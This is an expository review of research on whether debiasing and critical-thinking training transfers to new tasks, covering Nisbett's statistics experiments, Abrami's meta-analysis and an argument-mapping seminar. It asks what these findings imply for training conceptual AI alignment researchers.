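# Does rationality and debiasing training transfer? The outcome studies and what they imply for training conceptual alignment researchers

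## What transfer of reasoning is and how a study can detect it

Debiasing training aims to make people commit a known reasoning error less often. It includes statistics courses, critical-thinking classes, computer games and weekend workshops. Its teachers usually hope that someone who learns to avoid an error in a classroom will also reason better at work, or when deciding what to believe. Psychologists call this transfer, meaning that people apply what they learned in training to tasks that differ from the training tasks. They have studied it for more than a century and still disagree about how often it happens, partly because they have meant different things by "differ".

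Doubts about transfer often start from stories like one that Goldstone and Day (2017) retell in *Transfer of Knowledge*. Physics students who had learned to calculate how long a ball takes to fall from a tower did badly on an exam question about a ball falling down a well, and complained that they had not done any "well problems" in class. This is only an anecdote, but Goldstone and Day also point to a large body of research in which small changes of context caused similar failures.

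### Near and far transfer

Base-rate neglect is a common error in which people ignore the base rate, which is how common something is before one looks at the particular case. Suppose a teacher introduces the idea with 1,000 lottery tickets, of which 10 win. A scanner lights up for 9 of the 10 winning tickets, but also for 99 of the 990 losing ones. If it lights up for your ticket, how likely is the ticket to win? The scanner lights up for 108 tickets and only 9 of them win, so the chance is 9/108, or about 8 per cent. Someone who neglects the base rate might answer 90 per cent, because the scanner is right about 90 per cent of the tickets.

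The next exercise sheet replaces the tickets with patients, the winning tickets with patients who have a rare disease, and the scanner with a blood test. The numbers can stay the same. A student who solves the new problem shows near transfer, which is transfer to tasks of the same type with different content.

Years later the same student reads a new theory and finds the argument for it convincing. If only one theory in a hundred of this kind is right, and one wrong theory in ten also comes with a convincing argument, then the lottery arithmetic applies again and the theory is still probably wrong. But nobody gives the student these numbers or mentions the base rate. Applying the arithmetic here would be far transfer, which means transfer to a task that differs from the trained ones in structure, subject, setting or time.

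*Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, explains that psychologists split transfer into three steps. The learner has to recognise that the old knowledge is relevant, recall it accurately and apply it to the new case. Learners often fail at recognition because people attend more to the surface of a problem than to its structure. Goldstone and Day describe a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. People who have read a story about soldiers converging on a fortress seldom think of using it to solve the puzzle. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found that people did better if they first had to read and compare two such stories.

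### How far is far?

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that the dispute over far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing different kinds of transfer. They proposed nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from the training. Three concern what the learner carries over: how general the learned skill is (a fixed procedure or a broad principle), what change in performance is measured (speed, accuracy, a better approach), and how much the new task demands of memory. According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory lessons for older adults, these three dimensions imply that transfer is most likely when people go from a deep general principle to a specific task, when the old and new tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task demands little of memory.

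The other six dimensions concern context. For the base-rate rule they look like this:

| Dimension | Close to the lesson | Far from the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | another lottery | medicine, or a scientific theory |
| Physical context | the same classroom | a clinic, or one's desk at home |
| Temporal context | the same afternoon | years later |
| Functional context | an exercise for marks | a decision about treatment |
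| Social context | alone | in a meeting |
| Modality | a written question with numbers | a conversation |

Most real cases are near in some rows and far in others. *Transfer* gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in the autumn and, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the odds that a baby will have brown eyes. The conversation is near the course in subject and date but far from it in place and form of task.

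Barnett and Ceci therefore argued that a single effect size for far transfer makes little sense. Calling a test "far transfer" can also overstate how much it differs from the training. In the laboratory half of *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021), 196 psychology students at a Dutch university practised judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The far-transfer test consisted of Wason selection tasks, puzzles in which one picks the cards to turn over to check a rule. The structure of the puzzle was new, but the students took the test in the same session and online survey, shortly after a four-minute break, so it was about as near as a test can be in time, place and modality.

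Judging how far learning has transferred also takes some discretion. *Transfer* compares an experiment in which students applied facts about bat wings to aircraft design with another in which students failed to transfer what they had learned from one concept to another in the same section of a textbook chapter. It classes the first as the nearer transfer. That may be right, but the judgment is easier to make once one knows which experiment worked. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of brain-training research, relied on general guidelines because its author knew of no official method for deciding whether a test is near or far. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (LaFollette, Frank and colleagues, 2026) still attributes part of the disagreement about transfer to inconsistent uses of the word "context".

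### What a study needs

Suppose a class averages 10 out of 20 on a reasoning test before a course and 13 after it. The course may have caused all of that gain, but people also tend to do better on a second test because they have seen similar questions before, which is called a practice effect. Some may also have signed up after a run of poor decisions and would have recovered without help. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people measured at an unusual moment to be closer to their usual level later. A control group that takes both tests but not the course accounts for both effects. If the control group's average rises from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of the course is two points, not three.

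Without untrained controls, even a long and careful study can be hard to interpret. *Enhancing students' critical thinking skills* (Van Peppen et al., 2021) compared four ways of teaching students to avoid biased reasoning, and tested the students immediately, after three weeks and after nine months. Scores rose straight after the lessons and rose further after the delay, with no difference between the four methods. Both lasting improvement and growing familiarity with the test would produce this pattern. The Dutch experiments with the card puzzles found small gains on the far-transfer items, but they also had no untrained controls.

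Trainees expect to improve, unlike controls who do nothing, so a stronger design gives the controls some other course of similar length. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala and colleagues pooled earlier reviews of programmes that exercise memory and similar abilities. The apparent far transfer fell to zero once they controlled for placebo effects and for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. Those programmes drill a mental capacity rather than teach rules of reasoning, so the result does not settle whether debiasing training transfers.

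A study should assign people to the course at random, because those who choose to take it may already reason better than those who don't. Chess masters are on average more intelligent than other people, perhaps because clever children are more drawn to chess, but some researchers concluded that chess improves children's minds. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports three meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) on chess, music and working-memory training. They found small to moderate benefits overall, with smaller benefits in better-designed experiments.

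Random assignment makes the trained and control groups comparable, but dropout can undo this. If the weakest students quit a demanding course and miss the final test, while all the controls take it, the trained group will have a higher average even if nobody learned anything. Researchers therefore need to try to test everyone at the end, including those who quit, and to report how many people are missing from each group.

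Researchers must also choose what to measure. The easiest option is a self-report measure, in which participants rate their own reasoning. But someone who has given up a weekend and paid a fee has a motive to believe the training helped, and learning the names of twenty biases may make people feel sharper without changing their judgments. A performance measure avoids this problem by scoring the answers people give.

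A performance test can still reveal which skill it measures. In a cued test, such as an exam at the end of a base-rate lesson, the takers can tell that the researchers are measuring the trained skill. An uncued test hides this, for instance by placing one diagnosis problem in a long questionnaire on health. A cue spares learners the first step, recognizing that the skill applies, and outside the classroom nobody provides that cue. The card-puzzle study tested how much this matters by randomly assigning students to get a hint that the lesson was relevant, a reminder of the rules, or no help. All groups did about equally well, and the study concluded that students mainly have trouble applying what they know. Another possible explanation is that the students hardly needed the hint, because they took a reasoning test just after watching videos about reasoning.

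Finally, the test should come weeks or months after training, to measure retention, meaning how much of the effect remains. Immediate scores can rank teaching methods in the wrong order. *Transfer* describes research on interleaving, or mixing problem types during practice. Interleaving usually lowers scores while students practise, yet in an experiment with 54 middle-school classes, students who had mixed their mathematics problems scored 61 per cent on a surprise test a month later, against 38 per cent for those who had practised one type at a time. The test used new problems of the practised types, so it is better evidence of retention than of far transfer.

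Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, combined most of these features. They randomly assigned 154 Hungarian students to three groups. One spent three hours comparing examples of ten biases, including base-rate neglect, to find the principle behind each. Another only learned about the biases, and the controls had no training. Four weeks later the first group had improved, but only on tasks that involve statistical principles. The study was weakest at avoiding cues, because everyone had filled in another version of the questionnaire before the training, and the trained students could probably guess what the second one was for.

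### Effect size and sample size

Whether a difference of 2 points out of 20 is large depends on how much people's scores vary. An effect size, written d or g, therefore divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. (g is d with a small correction for small samples.) If the trained group averages 13, the controls average 11 and the standard deviation is 4, then d = (13 − 11)/4 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would then outscore about 69 per cent of the controls. Some studies instead compute d from the trained group's gain from before to after training. Here the gain is 3 points, so d = 3/4 = 0.75. This figure includes the practice effect, so it is not comparable with a d that compares the trained group with controls.

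Smaller effects take more people to detect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave the rule of thumb that a study needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of size d. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* sets out the derivation. With n people per group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. By convention, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to exceed that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above it. So d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), and solving for n gives 15.7/d².

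For d = 0.5 the rule gives 64 people per group, and for d = 0.2 it gives 400. The CBU statistics Wiki adds two people for safety. Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample. If a quarter of participants will drop out, a study that needs 64 people per group must enrol 86 per group.

Many training studies fall well short of this. Aczel and colleagues had about 50 students per group, which by the rule gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.57 or larger. An effect of 0.3 would be detected about one time in three. The rule somewhat understates their study's power, because it ignores that a pretest removes some of the noise. Still, a null result from a study of this size is weak evidence that training does nothing, especially for far transfer, where one would expect the smallest effects.

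### Conceptual alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them. Much of the work consists of experiments on existing systems. Conceptual alignment researchers study, mainly by argument, what notions such as goal, agency or optimization mean for AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, did much of the early work. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) includes topics such as logical uncertainty (how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved) and ontological crises (when a system's picture of the world changes so much that its goals no longer refer to anything in it).

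MIRI called the aim of this work deconfusion, which Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, described as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He thought that people were still confused in this way about "optimization" and about "aiming" an AI system at a task, and that researchers could not safely direct very powerful systems with such muddled notions.

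Conceptual alignment researchers get little feedback on their ideas. Soares granted that, for the time being, they must judge progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. They can build on a mistaken definition of agency for years, without the failed experiments that often reveal mistakes in experimental work. They therefore depend more on their own habits, such as asking how often theories of this kind turn out to be right, or resisting confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and read evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, was also president of the Center for Applied Rationality, which tried to teach such habits in workshops.

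The infinity example only partly fits this hope. Soares inherited better concepts than the mathematicians of 1700 had, but, as he says, he did not become a better reasoner than they were. People who have to develop new concepts cannot inherit them, so if general habits help at that stage, they must carry over from exercises with known answers to questions nobody has answered. Those questions are far from the classroom on nearly every row of Barnett and Ceci's scheme.

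## Statistics training and everyday reasoning: the Nisbett experiments

In the 1980s, University of Michigan psychologist Richard Nisbett and several colleagues tested whether people who learn an abstract rule use it on everyday problems. Educators had long assumed that they would. Plato urged future statesmen to study arithmetic because he thought it made even dull people quicker, and European schools later taught Latin for similar reasons. Psychologists had mostly given up the idea after Edward Thorndike found, in the early twentieth century, that people who practised one task, such as estimating the areas of rectangles, improved little even at closely related ones. *Teaching reasoning* (Nisbett, Fong and colleagues, 1987) argued instead that even brief training in rules of inference may lead people to use those rules more in everyday life.

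Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) argued in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that people already have rough versions of some statistical principles, and are more likely to use them where the role of chance is clear. For example, most people can see that they would learn little about a slot machine's odds from a few minutes of play, but fewer apply the same reasoning to a few days with a new colleague. So the training only had to get people to use familiar principles more often and more accurately.

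### The rule, a training problem and a test problem

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught the law of large numbers, which says that the larger a random sample is, the closer it is likely to be to the population it came from. They used an urn of gumballs, 70 per cent blue and 30 per cent red. The experimenter drew samples of one, four and twenty-five gumballs and recorded on a blackboard how far each was from 70 per cent blue. The share of blue gumballs in a sample of n has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n), which is about 46 percentage points for one gumball, 23 for four and 9 for twenty-five.

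One of the worked examples is about Susan, the artistic director of a ballet company. She hires 10 to 20 young dancers a year after auditions, and two or three of them usually dance so brilliantly that she expects them to become stars. Most of these dancers turn out to be only somewhat better than the rest, and Susan thinks they are frightened of success. The model answer treats each dancer as an urn of movements, some brilliant and most not, and the audition as a very small sample from it.

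Suppose Susan hires 20 dancers. One is a star with a 90% chance of dancing brilliantly at an audition, and the other 19 are ordinary dancers who each have a 10% chance. On average, 0.9 stars and 1.9 ordinary dancers will dance brilliantly that day. About two in three of the dancers who impress her are therefore ordinary, and they will look ordinary once she has watched them for a year. This is regression to the mean, and it would happen even if none of the dancers were afraid of anything.

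The matching test problem was about Janice, the head nurse in a home for the aged. She hires 15 to 20 nurses a year, and a few seem unusually warm and compassionate in their first days, but over the long run they turn out to be not much more caring than the others. Janice thinks that they build up a shell to protect themselves. A good statistical answer is that a few days are a small sample of a nurse's behaviour, so some ordinary nurses will seem exceptional by chance. To apply the ballet example here, participants had to see that the first days on the ward correspond to the audition. They also had to look past Janice's explanation, which sounds plausible and may be partly true.

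### What 25 minutes of training did

Fong and colleagues recruited 347 adults and high-school students in New Jersey and randomly assigned them, in small groups, to five conditions. In one, participants read four pages about sampling and watched the gumball demonstration. In another, they read three worked examples, including the ballet problem. In a third, they did both, which took about 25 minutes. The other two conditions included no real training. Participants in one went straight to the test, while those in the other first read a one-sentence statement of the law with a brief illustration, to test whether a mere mention was enough to change their answers.

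Everyone then wrote answers to 18 problems, and the law of large numbers was relevant to 15 of them. In a third of the problems chance was obvious, as with slot machines. Another third dealt with measurable things, such as grades or car repairs, and the rest with matters of taste or character, as in the nurses problem. A coder who did not know each person's training judged whether each answer used a statistical idea and, if so, whether it used the idea well. The last column below is the product of the two before it and gives the share of all answers that used a statistical idea well.

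| Training | Answers using a statistical idea | Share of those that were good | Good statistical answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule and urn | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The combined training doubled the share of good answers. The rule and the examples helped about equally, and their effects roughly added up. The one-sentence definition had almost no effect, so the longer training probably didn't work merely by putting the idea in people's minds.

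The worked examples all dealt with measurable things, but they helped just as much on problems about slot machines and nurses. A second experiment, with 166 Michigan undergraduates, tested this more directly. Each trained student learned the rule and saw examples of only one of the three kinds of problem. Controls used statistical ideas in 53 per cent of their answers, and the trained groups did so in 72 to 81 per cent. Trained students did no better on the kind of problem they had practised than on the other kinds. Fong and colleagues concluded that people reason with abstract rules and that teachers can improve those rules directly.

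But the transfer was nearer than it sounds. Fong and colleagues built the test from six problem structures, each written up in three settings, and the worked examples used three of the same structures. The nurse problem is the ballet problem with new characters. Trained participants took the test straight after the lesson and were told that the law might help with many of the problems. Fong and colleagues acknowledged that testing immediately had probably made the training look less tied to its subject matter.

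They also checked whether people had started to complain about small samples when the sample was in fact large. On four of the seven problems that could reveal this, training made no difference. On the other three, about 16 per cent of trained participants made the mistake, against 10 per cent of untrained ones. That is a small increase, but the training material also had a weakness. In one worked example, a student finds that 68 per cent of 110 baseball players performed better after they married, and the model answer is that marriage is good for baseball players. A sample of 110 is large enough to show that most of them improved, but not that marriage was the reason, since young players may improve anyway and the example had no comparison with players who stayed single. Learning from this example might have made people more confident in a bad inference.

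### Tests in disguise

Fong and colleagues then ran an early uncued test of the effects of a statistics course. They randomly picked 193 men from an introductory course with over 600 students and telephoned about half in the first week of term and the others in the last week. They introduced the call as a campus survey of opinions on sports and began with genuine opinion questions. None of the students voiced suspicion.

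One of the later questions was why baseball's Rookie of the Year, the best newcomer of the season, usually does worse in his second year. The statistical answer is that a player who wins the award has probably had an unusually good year, partly by luck. The share of students who gave this kind of answer rose from 16 per cent at the start of term to 37 per cent at the end, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Another question was why the best batting average two weeks into the season is around .450, when nobody has ever kept that up for a whole season. Statistical answers to that question rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

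Each student answered only once, so practice on the test cannot explain these gains. But the survey had no comparison group taking another course, and it did not measure retention, because the second round of calls came while the statistics course was still running. Even in the second round, only about one in seven students gave a good statistical explanation in answer to the Rookie question, up from roughly one in fifty in the first. Most of the statistical answers to that question were vague.

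Two further questions showed no improvement. One asked whether the better of two squash players should prefer a one-point or a five-point tie-breaker. The answer is five points, because a longer contest is a larger sample and leaves less to luck. The other asked students to criticise a large-sample study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for the lack of improvement. The two questions that did show gains both ask why an extraordinary start did not last, so perhaps the students learned only that pattern from the course and did not recognise that the law of large numbers also applies to a tie-breaker.

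Truong (2022) found further evidence that a lesson can work when learners don't know its purpose. He replicated an experiment in which Franca Agnoli and David Krantz used Venn diagrams to teach people that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. The training still carried over to new problems when Truong disguised its purpose.

Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people the law of large numbers with examples from one domain, then tested them in that domain or another, either immediately or two weeks later. On the immediate test, people did equally well whether or not they were tested in the domain they had trained in. After two weeks, they did as well as before in the trained domain but significantly worse in the other, though still better than people with no training. The lasting benefit seemed to depend more on how well people remembered the rule than on how well they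 remembered the details of the examples, which fits the view that they had learned something abstract. But the benefit outside the trained domain, which is the most relevant to far transfer, shrank after only two weeks.

Ploger and Wilson (1991) published a critical comment, *Statistical Reasoning*, in the same journal. They accepted that the training had a statistically significant effect, but pointed out that most of the college students still did not apply it to the problems afterwards. The table above supports their point, since even people who had both kinds of training gave a good statistical answer less than half of the time, minutes after the lesson. This is consistent with Nisbett's claim that abstract rules are teachable, but it is a reason for caution about whether trained people will apply a rule on a particular occasion when they need it.

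### Cost-benefit rules

Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) applied the same approach to economics in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*. One of their rules is to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. Suppose you bought tickets months ago for a basketball game in a nearby city. Tonight the star player is out, the other team is weak, and it has begun to snow. Many people feel they should go because they have paid. Under this rule, the ticket price is irrelevant because the money is gone either way, and the only question is whether the game is worth the drive.

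The researchers randomly assigned people without previous training to a short lesson or to none. *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, by Nisbett, reports that the sessions lasted less than an hour. Two weeks later the researchers telephoned the students, posing as opinion pollsters, and asked questions that looked nothing like those in the lesson. The trained students followed the rules more often than the untrained ones. Of the programme's experiments, this one comes closest to the design a transfer study needs, because it combined random assignment with a delay and a disguised test. Part of the outcome was self-reported behaviour, which is weaker evidence than answers to problems. Designers of debiasing games later claimed similarly lasting gains from a single session.

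A full economics course had less effect than the short lesson. Nisbett reports that students who had taken one economics course were no more likely to use cost-benefit rules than students who had taken none, but that economics professors used them much more than professors of biology or the humanities. The professors' much longer training may explain this difference, or people who already think this way may be more likely to become economists.

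It is harder to establish whether the trained students made better decisions. Nisbett points out that professors who use the rules have higher salaries, and that students who use them get better grades than their admission-test scores would predict. These are correlations, and a conscientious student might both use the rules and get better grades. The online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* also argues that many supposed sunk-cost errors are not errors, and that some reluctance to abandon a project may help individuals learn. If so, a higher test score shows that people learned the rule, but not whether they were right to use it in each case.

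### Graduate and undergraduate fields

Economists are one case of the wider question of whether years of training in a field change how people reason outside it. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) gave a reasoning test to first-year and third-year graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at Michigan. Two years later they retested a sample of the first-years. Some questions called for statistical reasoning. Others required people to spot a missing comparison. In one of these, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12 per cent fall in crime, and the strongest evidence against this claim is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two nearest cities of similar size.

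Based on the published test statistics, third-year psychology students scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher on these questions than first-years, which puts the average third-year above roughly nine in ten first-years. The gap was about 0.5 for medical students and close to zero for law and chemistry students. The retest two years later showed the same pattern. Lehman and colleagues attribute it to what each field teaches, since psychologists and doctors must constantly deal with uncertain outcomes and tangled causes, while chemists in their first years of graduate school seldom have to.

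The students chose their own fields, so self-selection could explain some of the differences. Testing the same people twice removes part of this problem, since a psychology student's gain cannot come from having started out better. The groups who took both tests had also started with similar scores on these questions, and a separate check with 129 medical students found no gain from retaking such a test after six weeks. Chemistry had lost about half of its students, mostly weaker ones. This should have raised the third-years' scores relative to the first-years', but chemistry still showed no gain in that comparison. The design cannot rule out that people who choose psychology are more ready to learn this kind of reasoning and would have learned more of it than chemists in any course.

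Psychology students gained less in a partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, than in the original study. Lehman and colleagues attributed this to students in experimental and physiological psychology, who went from 47 to 36 per cent correct, a drop that could be chance in groups of eight and nine people. Students in social, developmental, personality and clinical psychology went from 41 to 64 per cent. The researchers made this split only after seeing the weaker result, and they warned readers not to rely on it.

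If the split is real, knowing the formal rules of statistics may not be enough for transfer. Laboratory psychologists learn those rules too, but they have less practice applying them to everyday human behaviour, which is what most of the test was about. Social psychologists may also have learned which rival explanations tend to matter when the subject is people. Their high scores would then reflect knowledge of a subject as much as mastery of an abstract rule, which is a nearer kind of transfer than the researchers had in mind.

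Lehman and Nisbett (1990) studied the same question in undergraduates. As Axt and To (2024) report in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, students majoring in the social sciences improved more in statistical reasoning between their first and last years than those in the humanities or natural sciences. Undergraduates also choose their majors, so this result, like the graduate one, doesn't rule out self-selection.

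### Why logic was harder to teach

Conditional logic deals with statements of the form "if p, then q". In the classic version of the Wason card puzzle, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and four cards show A, B, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Few people correctly choose A and 7, the only cards that could pair a vowel with an odd number and so break the rule.

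In 1986, Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver tried to teach people to reason better with conditionals. According to Lehman and colleagues, neither an intensive session on conditional rules nor an entire logic course improved performance, and Nisbett reports that two years of graduate philosophy did not help either. Axt and To, however, report that a brief lesson in deductive reasoning did work, but only when people got both the abstract principles and examples to practise on. For the law of large numbers, either one had been enough.

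Cheng and her colleagues got better results by teaching people to think in terms of obligations, where doing one thing requires doing another. For example, a health official who must check that everyone entering a country has had a cholera vaccination needs to look only at the people who are entering and the people without the vaccination. This problem has the same form as the card puzzle, but most people find it much easier. The results for graduate students fit this account. Law students improved on conditional problems but not on statistical ones, and Lehman and colleagues attributed the improvement to constant practice with permissions and contracts, not to training in formal logic.

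Nisbett's explanation is that teaching works when it refines something people already do. Everyone has some sense that one bad meal does not prove a restaurant bad, and everyone deals with permissions, but few people need the less intuitive parts of formal logic in daily life. The explanation came after the results, and one could adjust it to fit almost any rule that turned out to be easy or hard to teach. Still, it agrees with a warning from Fong and colleagues, who deliberately left out problems that almost nobody approaches statistically without training and cautioned that a brief lesson might not help with those.

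## Critical-thinking courses in schools and universities

Nisbett's lessons lasted less than an hour and taught a rule or two. Schools and universities have terms or years, and many of them aim to teach critical thinking. The term is loose, but in 1990 an expert committee of the American Philosophical Association agreed on a definition that covers both skills, such as analysing and evaluating claims, and dispositions, such as being willing to question things.

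### What the average course achieves

In 2015 Philip Abrami and five colleagues published a meta-analysis of attempts to teach critical thinking to people from age six to adulthood. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023) summarizes the main results for teachers. Abrami's team searched for studies in English up to 2009 and extracted 867 effect sizes. Many came from courses that tested students before and after without a control group. These showed an average gain of 0.39 standard deviations, against 0.33 for studies with a control group and 0.30 for those that also assigned students at random. The differences are small, but one would expect them if practice and maturing account for part of a before-and-after gain.

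The team then kept only comparisons that had a control group and used a standardized test. That left 341 effect sizes with an average of 0.30, which means that the average trained student would outscore about 62 per cent of the controls. They also looked at three other outcomes:

| What the test measured | Average effect (g) | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| General critical thinking | 0.30 | 341 |
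| Critical thinking about the course's own subject | 0.57 | 97 |
| Critical-thinking dispositions | 0.23 | 25 |
| Knowledge of the subject | 0.33 | 140 |

Students seem to gain about twice as much on subject-specific tests as on general ones. Part of this difference arises because teachers and researchers wrote most of the subject-specific tests themselves, and such tests tend to resemble the lessons. On the 31 standardized subject-specific tests, the average effect was 0.40. In an Israeli study that Clearing House Unterricht uses as its example, twelfth-grade chemistry students learned a scheme for classifying and constructing questions. In the final test they read about topics such as a chocolate diet and came up with critical questions. The effect was very large, but the students had practised almost exactly this task.

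Longer courses did not do better. According to Clearing House Unterricht, the average effect was 0.66 for teaching that lasted up to two days, 0.33 for longer teaching of less than a semester, 0.27 for a full semester and 0.23 for more than a semester. The first figure is based on only 13 effect sizes, and the differences were not statistically significant, but if critical thinking built up steadily with practice, one would expect longer courses to have larger effects. Short lessons may show larger effects because students take the test while the material is still fresh.

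The effects also varied much more than chance would produce, and almost a quarter of the 341 effect sizes were negative, meaning that the control group did better. To find out what the successful courses had in common, Abrami's team coded whether the trained group had more discussion, more work on realistic problems, or more one-to-one mentoring than the controls. Courses with extra discussion alone had an average effect of 0.23, those with extra realistic problems alone 0.25, those with both 0.32, and those with all three 0.57. The last figure comes from only 19 effect sizes and is only just significantly higher than 0.32. The comparison is also between different studies, and a school that can give each student a mentor probably has other advantages.

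Whether critical thinking had its own course mattered less. The average effect was 0.26 for courses that taught only general principles, 0.29 for subject courses that taught the principles explicitly, 0.23 for subject courses that left them implicit, and 0.38 for a mixture of separate and subject teaching. These differences could be due to chance, though their order matches Nisbett's finding that teaching a rule with worked examples works better than teaching either alone.

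The evidence has two gaps that matter for training working adults. Only 17 effect sizes came from graduate students and adults, and their average of 0.21 was not reliably different from zero. Abrami's team also said there was still little if any evidence on the long-term effects of teaching critical thinking, a complaint Stephen Norris had made in 1985.

### Four years of college

A whole degree might improve critical thinking more than one course does. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) pooled studies of how students change during college and concluded that their critical-thinking skills and dispositions both improve substantially. But colleges that tried to build critical thinking into the whole curriculum did not necessarily produce larger long-term gains than others.

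It is hard to say how much of the improvement college causes. Students get four years older, and people of the same age who go straight to work may improve too. Dropout can also inflate the apparent gain in studies that compare first-year and final-year students at the same time.

Older studies tend to report larger gains than newer ones. The blog review Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) called the downward trend very clear, but could not tell whether the studies had got better or the colleges worse. If early studies exaggerated the gain, for instance by ignoring dropouts, college may never have taught much critical thinking, whereas if colleges got worse, they once knew how to teach it. Students may also now arrive with more of these skills and have less to gain.

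Recent figures suggest that critical thinking improves modestly during a degree. OECD's *Does Higher Education Teach Students to Think Critically?* analyses a test of reasoning and communication that students in six countries took between 2016 and 2021, and calls a degree a poor indicator of these skills. Conversable Economist's *Higher education and critical thinking* (2022) reports that 58 per cent of entering students were in the two lowest categories, compared with 47 per cent of those about to finish. If scores follow a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.28 standard deviations, roughly the average effect of a single course in Abrami's meta-analysis.

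These results are hard to reconcile. If one course adds 0.3, colleges that teach critical thinking in many courses should pull well ahead of the rest. Slate Star Codex found that dedicated critical-thinking classes do not explain the gains students make at college, and that logic and statistics courses are not especially effective either. A course may bring forward an improvement that other students make later anyway. Abrami's studies would have missed this because they mostly tested students soon after the teaching. The curriculum-wide efforts may also have been thin. Quintana and Schunn (2019) cite an estimate that over 90 per cent of American colleges offer "first-year seminars", in which critical thinking is one of the most common topics, alongside study skills and time management. They describe the evidence that these seminars work as scant.

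### An intensive seminar in argument mapping

An argument map is a diagram of how the claims in a text support one another. Suppose an article argues against widening a town's main road. It says that wider roads attract more cars, that the council has promised to cut traffic, and that the town cannot afford the work. The conclusion goes at the top of the map. Below it, one bracket labelled "because" holds the claims about cars and the promise, which support the conclusion only if both are true. The cost goes in a separate bracket, since it would be a reason not to widen the road even if the traffic argument failed. A thorough reader adds a dashed box for the unstated premise that the council ought to keep its promises. Objections go in brackets labelled "however".

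van Gelder (2015), in *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*, reviewed the evidence for courses built around such maps and considered them a promising way to teach general critical thinking. Many of the studies had no control group, though. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, ran a more careful one with first-year students at Princeton University.

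Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the 12-week seminar, in classes of fifteen. Each week they met for about three hours and worked in twos and threes, mapping the arguments in passages from academic philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. Three instructors walked around and helped, but rarely explained the readings. After each class, the students spent about five and a half hours on a problem set with new texts. For the first four weeks they filled in blanks in ready-made maps, and then they built their own. A common mistake was to treat two claims as independent reasons when each needed the other. Students could bring drafts to a help session and revise them before handing them in. They got detailed written comments but never saw a grade, because the instructors thought grades would distract from the comments.

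The controls were 56 other first-years. The researchers could not assign students at random, so they looked mainly for people who had wanted a place in the seminar and had not got one. Both groups took the logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, at the start of the semester and again 85 days later. Its questions are about short arguments on many subjects and looked nothing like the seminar's exercises. Half the students took one version first and half took the other, so a difference in difficulty between them could not explain the results.

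The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the controls 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues report this as an effect of 0.71, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. They seem to have divided the difference by the standard deviation of the students' gains, about 3 questions, which makes the effect larger than it would be in most other studies. Dividing by the standard deviation of starting scores, 4.1 questions, gives about 0.5. The seminar group also started 1.5 questions lower, so it had more room to improve, and some regression to the mean was likely. When the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the seminar's advantage fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5, or about 0.4 standard deviations. That is still a good result for a test so unlike the training, but it is closer to Abrami's average than 0.71 is.

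In a second comparison, 15 seminar students and 44 students from a large philosophy lecture course wrote coursework essays on the same topics after the same readings. A grader who did not know who had written each essay or what the study was about gave the seminar essays higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding. The effect size was 0.87, but with so few essays the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

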